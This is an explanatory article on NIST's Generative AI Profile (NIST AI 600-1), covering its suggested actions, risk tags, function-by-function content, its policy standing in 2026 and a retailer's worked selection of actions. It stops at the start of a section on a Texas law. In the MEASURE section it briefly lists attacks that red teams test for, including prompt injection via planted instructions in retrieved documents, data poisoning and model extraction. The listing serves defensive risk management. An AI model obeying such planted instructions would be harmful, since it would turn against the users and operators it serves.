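# The suggested actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1)

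## What the Profile is and how a suggested action is written

The Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video and other synthetic content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published it on 26 July 2024. Tables of suggested actions take up more than half of its pages. A count gives 212 actions; NIST put the number at "just over 200" in its announcement the same day, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. NIST built the tables on an older document, and they are hard to understand without it.

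### The framework underneath

That document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released in January 2023. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary and is for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions.

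GOVERN covers the organisation's policies, its lines of responsibility, and whether its people take risk seriously. It applies throughout the other three functions. MAP establishes the context, meaning what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might hurt. By the end of MAP, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. MEASURE covers testing and monitoring the system, with numbers where possible and qualitative methods otherwise. MANAGE covers acting on the results by deciding which risks to treat first, committing people and money to them, and responding when something goes wrong. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out the functions, says most users would start with GOVERN and go on to MAP, but it leaves the order open.

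Each function divides into categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories: 19 under GOVERN, 18 under MAP, 22 under MEASURE and 13 under MANAGE. A subcategory is a numbered outcome, and each organisation decides how to achieve it. NIST words the outcome as a state of affairs rather than an instruction. For instance, MAP 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", where risk tolerance means the amount of risk an organisation decides to accept.

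NIST's AI RMF Playbook, a separate online companion to the framework, suggests actions for achieving the outcome in every subcategory. These actions concern AI in general, and NIST invites readers to use as many or as few as suit them. The Profile does not replace the Playbook. NIST states at the head of the Profile's tables that the actions in the framework and the Playbook already apply to generative AI, and it encourages organisations to use them.

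This matters because the Profile has actions for only some subcategories. It covers 15 of the 19 under GOVERN and 9 of the 18 under MAP. It omits MAP 1.5, MAP 3.5 on human oversight, and GOVERN 2.3 on executives' responsibility for decisions about risk. NIST's advice on executive responsibility is in the Playbook, so a reader who has only the Profile might conclude that NIST offers none.

### A profile for generative AI

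NIST defines a profile as an application of the AI Risk Management Framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a cross-sectoral profile, which covers activities common to many industries, such as using large language models or buying AI services. It fits the definition a little awkwardly because a hospital and a bank, for example, have different risk tolerances, and NIST could not tailor the document to either one. The document is closer to a collection of material that each could use to make its own profile.

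NIST produced the Profile in response to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In section 4.1(a)(i)(A), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. Chloe Autio, Reva Schwartz and six other NIST staff and guest researchers wrote the text. NIST published a draft in April 2024 and the final version 270 days after the order.

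The writers drew on public comments and on NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group, an open body of more than 2,500 members that worked in a virtual workspace. The group confined itself to four matters:

- governance
- content provenance, the record of where a piece of digital content came from and how it changed
- testing before deployment
- incident disclosure, the reporting of failures and harms

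NIST acknowledges that, as a result, the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations". The list therefore reflects the working group's agenda as much as a survey of what can go wrong. For example, MEASURE 2.2 is about evaluations that involve human subjects, yet the first action under it concerns statistical bias in content provenance. NIST also cites this focus to explain the missing subcategories, and says it may add them later.

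### The twelve risks

Before the tables NIST defines twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN Information or Capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content, confidently stated (the usual word is "hallucination").
3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content: incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime.
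4. Data Privacy: leaks or misuse of personal and sensitive data.
5. Environmental Impacts: damage from the heavy use of computing power.
6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. Human-AI Configuration: people relying on a system too much, shunning it without good reason, or growing attached to it.
8. Information Integrity: misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns.
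9. Information Security: easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack the AI system itself.
10. Intellectual Property: copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content: chiefly synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.
12. Value Chain and Component Integration: data, models or software from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted.

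The risks are listed in alphabetical order, so their numbers don't indicate importance. NIST included only risks that had some empirical evidence behind them in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

### One entry, field by field

The Profile has one table for each subcategory it covers. The top of the table gives the outcome, the rows below it give the actions, and the last line lists "AI Actor Tasks". An AI actor task is a kind of work on an AI system, such as development, deployment or oversight.

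GOVERN 1.3 is a fair specimen. Its outcome is that an organisation has ways to determine how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. Seven actions follow, and the second concerns the approval of deployments. In condensed form the entry runs:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action ID | GV-1.3-002 |
| Suggested action | Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, review them within the "go/no-go" process for deployment, and base them on measured capabilities and risks |
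| GAI risks | CBRN Information or Capabilities; Confabulation; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| AI actor tasks (for the whole of GOVERN 1.3) | Governance and Oversight |

Each Action ID shows where the action belongs in the Profile. In GV-1.3-002, GV stands for GOVERN (the other prefixes are MP, MS and MG), 1.3 is the subcategory, and 002 marks the second action under it. The numbers do not rank actions by urgency. Some IDs contain typos, which can cause problems when the tables are loaded into a spreadsheet. For example, the first action under GOVERN 4.3 is printed as "GV4.3--001" instead of "GV-4.3-001".

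The text of the action comes next and, like most of them, opens with a verb: "Establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria". Before deciding whether to release a system, an organisation would write down how well it must score or how much assurance it must have, and would refuse to release it if it falls short. The thresholds should reflect the organisation's measurements of the system's capabilities and risks. NIST does not specify a metric or a number, so a firm that tolerates one invented answer in twenty and a firm that tolerates one in a thousand could both truthfully report that they had carried out GV-1.3-002.

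The risk tags link the action to three of the twelve risks but do not show how much it would reduce any of them. A missing tag is weak evidence that an action is irrelevant to a risk. For example, a release threshold could also cover leaks of personal data, but GV-1.3-002 has no Data Privacy tag. Some tags also differ from the list of risks. "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" becomes "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" in the tables, and GV-1.4-002, on acceptable use policies, has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve.

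The line of actor tasks belongs to the subcategory as a whole, and NIST warns that not every task in it will apply to every action above it. It is the field most easily misread, because it looks like an assignment of work. "Governance and Oversight" under GOVERN 1.3 covers all seven actions, including GV-1.3-003, which calls for a plan, before anyone develops highly capable models, to test them for dangerous abilities. Only a developer, the organisation that builds a model, can do that. Either the developer or the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, could carry out GV-1.3-002, since both decide whether to release something and both have people who do governance and oversight.

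The only task listed at the foot of the MAP 2.2 table is "End Users", but the table's first action is to identify and document how a system relies on upstream sources of data. An ordinary chatbot user cannot do this. Whoever applies the Profile therefore has to work out who is responsible for each action. NIST likewise says that organisations should decide which actions apply to whom based on their own circumstances and uses of generative AI.

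### Outcomes, controls and legal duties

A suggested action is a step towards a subcategory's outcome but does not guarantee it. An organisation could set its deployment thresholds and still have no sensible way of deciding how much risk management it needs. It could also achieve GOVERN 1.3's outcome in another way, with or without help from the Playbook. Actions and outcomes usually differ in grammar, but the action GV-1.7-001 is worded like an outcome and begins "Protocols are put in place".

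An action is not a security control either. A control is a requirement specific enough for an auditor to check whether an organisation meets it. An auditor could ask to see the thresholds under GV-1.3-002, but the entry gives no criteria for failing them. NIST has a long-established catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, which it is adapting to AI in a separate project, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. Martin Stanley, one of the Profile's eight authors, explained in GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards* that the overlays build on existing security controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) is a twelve-page table that matches elements of the Profile to controls in that framework, a rival catalogue published outside NIST. There would be little need for such a table if the Profile's actions already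 worked as controls.

The suggested actions create no legal duties. Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to produce the Profile but did not require companies to follow it. Some actions, such as GV-1.1-001, call for aligning the development and use of generative AI with applicable laws, including those on privacy and copyright, but those laws bind an organisation whether or not it uses the Profile. If a statute or contract refers to the Profile, any obligation comes from that statute or contract.

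### Standing in December 2026

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the Profile but did not withdraw the Profile itself. That month, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* still described the Profile as "Developed in part to fulfill" the October 2023 order (NIST, 2025). By June 2026 the page no longer had that phrase, but it still included the Profile and carried a notice that the AI RMF "is being revised".

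The revision follows from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration told NIST to remove topics including misinformation and climate change from the framework. NIST plans to update the Playbook afterwards. For the Profile, there is only a general statement in the 2024 text that future revisions will add subcategories, risks and actions. Every Action ID in the Profile contains a subcategory number from the framework, so if NIST renumbers or drops subcategories before it updates the Profile, some IDs will no longer match the framework.

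*Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that US government documents would call AI "super intelligence", and NIST's recent publications use the abbreviation SI. NIST has renamed its separate cybersecurity profile the *Cyber SI Profile*, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

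New texts appeared under the new name in November 2026, and some cover subjects close to the Profile's. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on how organisations handle failures of AI systems and attacks on them. A week later, NIST (2026) opened a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for comment until 18 December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November, also as a draft for comment. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from access to a model. None of these texts revises the AI RMF or the Profile.

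The current text is therefore still the July 2024 version, and parts of it are dated. For example, its discussion of CBRN risk relies on studies in which language models available in 2023 gave would-be planners of biological attacks "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries".

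## What the actions ask for, function by function

The 212 actions belong to 49 subcategories. MEASURE has about a third of the actions and MAP has the fewest. A count of the rows in the published tables gives:

| Function | Subcategories with actions | Actions | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 15 | 58 | GOVERN 6.1, risks from third parties (10) |
| MAP | 9 | 39 | MAP 4.1, legal risks of data and components (10) |
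| MEASURE | 16 | 72 | MEASURE 1.1, choice of metrics, and MEASURE 2.7, security (9 each) |
| MANAGE | 9 | 43 | MANAGE 2.2, upkeep of deployed systems, and MANAGE 3.2, monitoring of pre-trained models (9 each) |
| Total | 49 | 212 | |

The final text has "more than 200" actions, as *NIST's New Generative AI Profile* (2024), a note from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, correctly reports. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, mistakenly gives the final count as "over 400", which was the figure for the April 2024 draft.

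### GOVERN

Most actions under GOVERN result in a document, such as a policy, a contract or a plan. One of the most consequential is GV-1.3-007, a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". NIST leaves each organisation to decide what is unacceptable. The action before it, GV-1.3-006, mentions significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already happening, and large-scale risks that "could occur". Almost any capable system poses some risk of the last kind, so the plan is of little use until someone writes down what would trigger it.

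GV-2.1-005 concerns protection for whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or that it poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. That standard is hard to meet for an employee worried about a model that nobody has evaluated yet.

Seventeen of the 58 actions concern suppliers. NIST explains elsewhere in the Profile that many organisations reuse a small number of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, because such models are hard to train. Under GOVERN 6.1, an organisation would keep a list of approved providers (GV-6.1-007) and write contracts that specify who owns the content and how secure the service must be (GV-6.1-004). It would also reserve the right to evaluate a supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006), though a small customer may find it hard to get a large AI company to agree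 to this.

The seven actions under GOVERN 6.2 deal with failures at a supplier. They include rehearsing the response to an incident (GV-6.2-003) and checking contracts for terms that shift liability or let the vendor collect data without authorisation (GV-6.2-007). Both are easier for an organisation that has carried out GV-1.6-003, under which each entry in its inventory of AI systems would record the underlying model and its version, known faults, and the people responsible for oversight. When someone finds a fault in a model, the organisation can look up which of its tools use that model.

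### MAP

The first actions under MAP are about a system's context. Under MP-1.1-003, an organisation would plan how to measure the risks it has found, and the plan may cover weaknesses in its team, such as groupthink or overreliance on numbers. Under MP-1.1-004, it would list foreseeable illegal uses that exceed its risk tolerance.

MAP 4.1 has ten actions, mostly on data and intellectual property. Several apply before or during training: documenting how the organisation selects its training data (MP-4.1-004), setting rules for the data's quality and retention (MP-4.1-005), and checking that any use of proprietary or sensitive material is lawful (MP-4.1-010). Others, such as checking outputs for personal information (MP-4.1-009), apply once a system is producing content.

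Under MP-4.1-008, an organisation would reassess the risks when it adapts a model to a new domain, and would set up a warning system to detect use in domains that the original assessment did not cover. For example, if staff began summarising medical records with a tool assessed for insurance letters, the earlier judgement that its errors were tolerable might no longer hold.

Some of these actions would fit equally well under another function. MP-4.1-002, on responding to infringement claims, and MP-2.3-003, on deploying fact-checking techniques, are both under MAP, though they are closer to managing a risk than to understanding a context. An operations team that read only the MANAGE tables would miss the infringement process. GV-3.2-005 is under GOVERN but could easily be under MAP, since it covers threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack or misuse a system and how).

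### MEASURE

Many of the actions under MEASURE involve red-teaming, which NIST defines as a structured exercise to probe an AI system for flaws and vulnerabilities, such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs. It often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the system's developers. MS-2.7-007 applies it to security and names what the testers should try:

- getting the system to help attack other systems, for example by writing malicious code or more convincing phishing messages
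- prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the system's input, or in a document it is likely to retrieve
- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data
- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data
- model extraction, which reconstructs a model by querying it
- sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use up as much computing power as possible

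The list is from 2024 and is out of date on autonomous agents. Only one of its 212 actions mentions them, MS-2.7-001, which includes them in a series of threats. The draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST released in November 2026 is a better starting point for a red team testing an agent today, because it concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence.

NIST says that the quality of test results depends on the team's background and expertise. It describes teams of ordinary users, teams of specialists, teams that combine the two, and teams of people working with a generative model. Large groups of ordinary users can bring experiences that specialists lack, while specialists can check or rewrite the users' prompts. Under MS-1.3-003, the people who run the tests should not be directly involved in developing the model.

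The suggested action in MS-2.13-001 is to build a measurement error model for each metric an organisation uses before deployment, to show that the metric has construct validity, meaning that it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Suppose a company estimates how often its chatbot produces hateful content by counting the replies that an automatic classifier flags. The classifier may miss coded insults and flag harmless quotations, and people who label a sample by hand may disagree with one another. A measurement error model estimates how much of the score comes from such faults, so that the company can tell whether a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent is a real improvement. This is among the most technically demanding actions in the Profile, and it is the only one under MEASURE 2.13.

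It also responds to a weakness NIST acknowledges in an appendix, which is that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or may not match the conditions of use. NIST's examples include intelligence tests and professional licensing exams. A model that scores well on a licensing exam written for humans may still be unreliable in that profession. MS-2.5-001 therefore warns against inferring performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments.

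### MANAGE

Under MG-2.4-004, an organisation would set criteria for switching a system off and review them regularly. For instance, a retailer might decide in advance to shut down its chatbot if it gives one customer's address to another. Under the other three actions in the subcategory, staff would escalate an incident to whoever has authority over risk once it meets the criteria (MG-2.4-002), fix the underlying problem to a timetable (MG-2.4-003), and tell the people affected why the system is going offline and what they can use instead (MG-2.4-001).

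All this assumes that the organisation can switch the system off, which GV-1.7-001 covers. The plan to halt a dangerous project is in GV-1.3-007. Anyone writing a shutdown procedure needs all of these entries, but the profile doesn't cross-reference them.

Much of the rest of MANAGE is more monitoring and documentation. Exceptions include MG-1.3-001, which mentions the option of releasing a model in stages, and MG-3.2-005, which suggests using filters to block illegal, false or violent content, including sexual images of children.

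In MG-4.3-003, NIST suggests reporting incidents as the law requires. Its two examples, health data breaches and autonomous vehicle crashes, come from US rules for particular sectors. NIST acknowledged in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents in general. After a workshop in May 2026, it said the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users during an incident also still needed clarifying.

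### From one line to a programme of tests

The actions differ greatly in how much work they involve. GV-4.2-002 reads in full: "Include relevant AI Actors in the GAI system risk identification process." GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI, and AI actors are the people and organisations that play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. The action does not specify which actors are relevant or what they should do.

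MS-2.11-002, on fairness, is a programme of tests. An organisation would:

- compare how well the system serves different demographic groups and subgroups, and what it allocates to each
- run field tests with members of those groups to estimate how likely they are to encounter biased content
- red-team the system with counterfactual prompts, which change a detail such as a person's sex, and with low-context prompts such as "leader" or "bad guys", which leave the model to supply the details
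- apply standard fairness metrics wherever the system feeds into a decision with a categorical or numeric result
- develop further metrics with experts and the communities affected
- sample real traffic after launch and have people label the denigrating content in it

The standard metrics can conflict. Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist job applicants. Demographic parity requires the same proportion of each group to reach the shortlist. Equal opportunity requires the same proportion of the *qualified* applicants in each group to reach it. Equalized odds requires this too, and also requires the same proportion of the unqualified applicants in each group to reach it.

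Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified, and 25 of 100 in another. A model that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it shortlists 50 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. NIST names all three metrics for use "where appropriate" and leaves the choice to the organisation.

The 212 suggested actions are counted equally, although some take far more work than others. An organisation could carry out GV-4.2-002 by inviting the right people to a meeting, while MS-2.11-002 would take statisticians, recruited participants and paid annotators, and part of it would continue for as long as the system was in use.

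Some actions also repeat others. Five are about reassessing a model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data: MP-4.1-007, MS-2.6-003, MS-2.7-008, MG-3.1-001 and MG-3.1-003. They differ in detail, but one good procedure could cover them all. So if a company reported that it had completed 150 of the 212 actions, readers would learn very little about how much it had done.

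### What the tags count

The tables contain 430 risk tags, about two per action, after merging variant spellings and excluding the stray "Civil Rights violations" tag on GV-1.4-002.

| Risk tag | Actions |
|---|---|
| Information Integrity | 73 |
| Human-AI Configuration | 58 |
| Harmful Bias and Homogenization | 57 |
| Information Security | 51 |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | 36 |
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | 31 |
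| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | 31 |
| Data Privacy | 29 |
| Intellectual Property | 28 |
| Confabulation | 18 |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | 14 |
| Environmental | 4 |

Information Integrity is the most common tag because many of its actions concern content provenance, one of the working group's four subjects. Of the 73 actions with the tag, 36 contain the word "provenance" and another 9 describe it in other terms, such as "content lineage". The remaining 28 cover other subjects.

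These 45 actions rely on a fairly small set of techniques. A developer can attach metadata recording who or what made the content, when, and how it has changed. It can embed a visible or hidden watermark. It can also keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the content, and match copies against it later. Under MS-2.7-005, an organisation would measure how reliable these methods are, including how often they give false positives and false negatives. This is one of the more useful provenance actions, because a detector that labels genuine photographs as synthetic could itself do harm.

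The profile's emphasis on content provenance is strained in some actions. Under MS-4.2-004, an organisation would record when people override the system's decisions and consider whether the overrides relate to content provenance. But a doctor who overrules a model, for example, is more likely to be correcting a wrong answer than responding to a missing watermark. MEASURE 2.10 is about privacy risk, but one of its three actions is to ask users what they expect of content provenance.

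The number of actions tagged with a risk is poor evidence of how serious that risk is. Only four actions are tagged with environmental impact, all under MEASURE. An organisation that follows them would estimate its energy and water use and check whether its carbon offsets work, but would find no MANAGE action with that tag.

### Searching by tag

The tags would be most useful as an index, but they are unreliable. Filtering the tables by Data Privacy returns 29 actions, none of them from MEASURE 2.10, the privacy subcategory. The most important omission is MS-2.10-001, which suggests red-teaming a system to check whether it reveals personal or biometric information, reproduces its training data or gives away users' locations. That action is tagged Human-AI Configuration, Information Integrity and Intellectual Property. The filter does return MS-1.3-003, which is about keeping a model's developers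 from running the tests on it and has no obvious connection with privacy.

GV-6.2-005, in a subcategory on contingency plans, covers redundancy, meaning backups, for data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Its only tag is Harmful Bias and Homogenization, so a security team searching by the Information Security tag would not find it. MS-2.12-001, on safety to physical environments, has only the tag for dangerous, violent or hateful content.

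Some tags also don't match the names of the risks, so a spreadsheet filter set to a risk's exact name can miss relevant actions. Two actions are tagged "CBRN Information and Capability" instead of "CBRN Information or Capabilities", including GV-1.3-007, the action to devise a plan for halting a dangerous system. Filters set to "Environmental Impacts" or "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", the names in NIST's list of twelve risks, would return nothing. A user can fix the names in a few minutes but has to read the actions to find missing tags.

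### The instruction to revise the framework

The tags have also become politically relevant. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST repeats the recommendation on the framework's website.

The instruction names the framework but not the Profile. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The Profile does, in its description of Information Integrity and in some of its actions. It is unclear how much of the list would have to change if NIST applied the same policy to the Profile.

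The tags greatly overstate how many actions concern the topics the administration objects to. Of the 212 actions, 118 have at least one of the tags Information Integrity, Harmful Bias and Homogenization, or Environmental, but each tag covers much more than the topic at issue. MG-4.1-006, for example, has the Information Integrity tag but is about tracking changes to datasets, not misinformation. GV-6.2-005, which covers backups, is among the 118 only because of an odd choice of tag. NIST could also rewrite its definition of Information Integrity, which refers to misinformation campaigns, without changing any of the 73 actions that have the tag.

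Deleting the terms themselves would change very little. Only three actions contain "misinformation": MP-5.1-002, MS-1.1-002 and MG-2.2-005. In each it is one item in a list, so an editor could delete it without affecting the rest of the action. No action mentions climate change or uses the phrase "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion". Five use "diverse", "inclusive" or "equitable", but not always in that sense. GV-2.1-002, for example, refers to incident response teams with "diverse composition and responsibilities".

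The larger effect could come through changes to the framework's own outcomes. MAP 1.2 refers to teams that "reflect demographic diversity", and NIST also says in the framework that a diverse team helps people share ideas and notice problems. MEASURE 2.11 is about fairness and bias, and MEASURE 2.12 is about environmental impact. NIST might reword these outcomes or leave some of them alone. If it deleted all three, 11 of the Profile's actions would lose the outcomes they belong to: two under MAP 1.2, five under MEASURE 2.11 and four under MEASURE 2.12. Even then, there would be technical reasons to keep some of the actions. MS-2.11-005, for instance, is a check on how much of the training data is synthetic. It is intended to prevent model collapse, in which a model trained on too much AI-generated material loses the variety of the original data.

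## How an organisation is meant to choose among the actions

The Profile is voluntary, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide which of the 212 actions apply to it. How an organisation carries them out depends on the type of risk, the system and the stage of the system's life. NIST's only guidance on dividing up money and staff time is that organisations "may additionally wish to allocate" them according to the severity and likelihood of harm.

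That is reasonable advice, but it isn't a procedure. An organisation that follows it still has to work out where to start.

### Risk tolerance and risk tiers

An organisation can use severity and likelihood to choose among the actions only once it has decided how much harm it will accept. Eight of the actions refer to this risk tolerance. Under MG-1.3-001, for example, the organisation would mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk that exceeds it. None of the eight covers setting the tolerance. The closest, GV-1.3-006, covers re-evaluating existing tolerances, and NIST left MAP 1.5, the subcategory on determining risk tolerance, out of the Profile.

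Some organisations have no risk tolerance levels to re-evaluate. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, pointed out in its 2024 *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI* that not all AI developers had established them. A shop or town council buying its first chatbot is unlikely to have set any.

Many organisations also sort their systems into risk tiers, such as low, medium and high, and give the higher tiers more scrutiny. GV-1.3-001 lists nine factors to consider when defining tiers for generative AI, including possible malicious use, new security vulnerabilities, psychological effects on users, and performance that varies over time. NIST doesn't weight the factors, suggest a number of tiers or specify which actions belong to which tier. It says in an appendix that organisations may keep their existing tiers.

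The next action, GV-1.3-002, is to set minimum thresholds for release, which means turning the organisation's risk tolerance into criteria a tester can check. It makes sense to do these three actions under GOVERN 1.3 before choosing any others, although NIST does not prescribe that order.

### An illustration: a retailer's assistant

Suppose a retailer wants to put a customer-service assistant on its website, using a vendor's model. When a customer asks a question, the assistant searches the retailer's documents and passes the relevant passages to the model, which writes the answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

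The retailer first sets its tolerance, which is at most one wrong answer in 200 about refunds, prices and delivery, and no reply that gives one customer's details to another. The first limit determines how much testing it needs. If the true error rate were 1 in 200, the chance of no errors in 600 test questions would be 0.995^600, or about 5 per cent. So 600 correct answers in a row would be fairly good evidence that the assistant is within the limit. If the assistant made one error, the retailer would need about 950 questions for the same confidence. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask.

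Next, the retailer sets aside the actions that only the model's developer can carry out. One is MS-2.11-005, which concerns the share of synthetic data in the training data, because the retailer has never seen the training data. The AI actor tasks listed under MEASURE 2.11 don't help identify this as a developer's action, because they include deployment and omit development. The retailer can still ask the vendor about that share, and MG-3.1-005 suggests reviewing the model cards and system cards in which developers describe their models.

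Some actions need to be split between the vendor and the retailer. The first half of MS-2.5-005 is about verifying where the training and test data came from, which is mostly a matter for the vendor. The second half is about verifying that the data used for retrieval is "grounded", which the retailer can do because it wrote the documents.

The retailer then picks Confabulation, Data Privacy and Information Security as its main risks. Filtering the tables by Confabulation returns 18 actions. Some are useful, such as MS-2.5-003, on checking the sources that a system cites. Others aren't much use to this retailer. For example, MS-2.9-001 includes gradient-based attributions, which trace an output back to parts of the input. This requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor's customer usually lacks.

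None of the 18 actions is under MAP. The filter misses MP-2.3-001 (comparing a system's output with known facts), MP-2.3-003 (fact-checking techniques) and MS-2.5-005 because they have only the Information Integrity tag. These three are among the most direct ways to catch an assistant inventing a returns policy. Adding Information Integrity to the search would include them, but it would raise the number of results from 18 to 86, more than half of them about content provenance.

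It would be better to read all the tables once. They take up 34 pages. After doing so, the retailer might settle on eight actions to start with:

| Action | What the retailer does | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Sets the limits for release | Head of customer service | Limits signed and dated before testing |
| GV-6.2-007 | Agrees with the vendor who is responsible for incidents and for changes to the model | Procurement | The signed contract terms |
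| MP-2.3-001 | Tests answers against known facts | Service quality team | The questions, the agreed answers and the scores |
| MP-2.3-003 | Checks prices in replies against the price database before sending them | IT | A log of the replies it blocked |
| MP-4.1-009 | Scans replies for personal data | Privacy officer | Results of a test with invented customer records |
| MS-2.5-005 | Checks that the assistant's documents are correct and current | Policy manager | A list of documents, each with a named reviewer and date |
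| MS-2.7-007 | Red-teams the assistant, especially for prompt injection | Security team | The attacks tried, the faults found and the results of a retest |
| MG-2.4-004 | Sets criteria for switching the assistant off | Operations director | The criteria and the record of a practice shutdown |

The retailer added the owners and the evidence itself, because the Profile has no fields for either. Filtering by the retailer's three main risks would have returned 81 actions in total but missed three of these eight. All three deal with wrong answers, the assistant's most likely failure.

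The shortlist is a minimum for launch. The retailer would need to revisit the shortlist if it fine-tuned the model, or if it let the assistant issue refunds, since a wrong answer would then cost money before anyone could correct it.

### Tiers and controls that others have built

The retailer had to devise its own risk tolerance and its own way of ranking risks. Ready-made versions exist, but they can give very different results.

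Patrick Hall, whom NIST names among the Profile's authors, and Daniel Atherton published *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (2024), a set of working materials that do sort measures by level of risk. For low-risk systems, they suggest only model testing, meaning largely automated benchmarks. They add red-teaming for medium-risk systems, and for high-risk systems they also add structured experiments and human feedback.

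To find the tier, a user rates the likelihood and impact of an incident on five-point scales and looks up the combination in a matrix. Hall and Atherton adapted the matrix from older NIST guidance on risk assessment. On the likelihood scale, an incident that happens more than 100 times a year rates very high, and one that happens less than once a year but more than once in ten years rates low.

The retailer could use these tiers, but it should check the results. Suppose the assistant gives muddled delivery dates several times a week, with little harm to anyone. Very high likelihood and low impact put this in Tier 4, which is low risk. Suppose the retailer also expects a severe leak of customer records once every few years. Low likelihood and high impact put the leak in Tier 4 too. If those were its worst risks, the retailer would do only model testing and skip red-teaming for prompt injection,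 which could cause such a leak. Most retailers would probably want to move the leak up a tier or two.

Hall and Atherton aligned the materials with the April 2024 draft and refer to subcategories rather than individual actions, so anyone using the materials with the final text has to find the relevant actions in it.

California has a stricter scale for its own government. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) is a form that state bodies must complete for every generative AI system they buy, renew or build. It rates a system on its use, the data it handles and the harm a security breach would do, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall risk level. A chatbot for the public is at least a moderate risk, and any system that processes personal information is a high risk. The retailer's assistant would be a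 high risk because customers would type their names and order numbers into it.

At the moderate and high levels, officials answer further questions, including how they will catch hallucinations and how people can get an error corrected. The form also has sample safeguards for particular uses. For public chatbots, these include a test plan with "crafty prompts" and a banner warning that the tool can make mistakes. A reader can see what to do fairly quickly from the form, but less easily from the Profile's tables.

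The form is evidence that a public agency uses the AI RMF, but not that it uses the Profile's actions. The California Department of Technology says the assessment is meant to align with the AI RMF, and its list of references includes the AI RMF but not the Profile.

The Secure Controls Framework mapping of March 2026 matches individual actions to controls in that catalogue, for companies that already use it. Each match has a type and a strength. GV-1.3-003, on testing for dangerous capabilities, is a "subset" of a control on AI testing, with a strength of 10. The other matches under GOVERN 1.3 are partial overlaps with a strength of 5. A company can use the table to see which actions its existing controls might already partly cover.

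A match does not prove that the company has carried out the action. GV-1.3-004 is about asking stakeholder communities which uses of a system are unacceptable, but the matching control is a steering committee or advisory board of senior executives, which a company could set up without asking anyone outside it. The entry for GV-1.3-001, on risk tiers, is "No applicable SCF control", so companies that start from the mapping get no help with one of the decisions that the rest of their selection depends on.

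### The Texas defence

Choosing badly from a voluntary list normally has no legal consequences of its own, but it might in Texas. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and one of its defences refers to the Profile by name. The act applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state (Texas Legislature, 2025).

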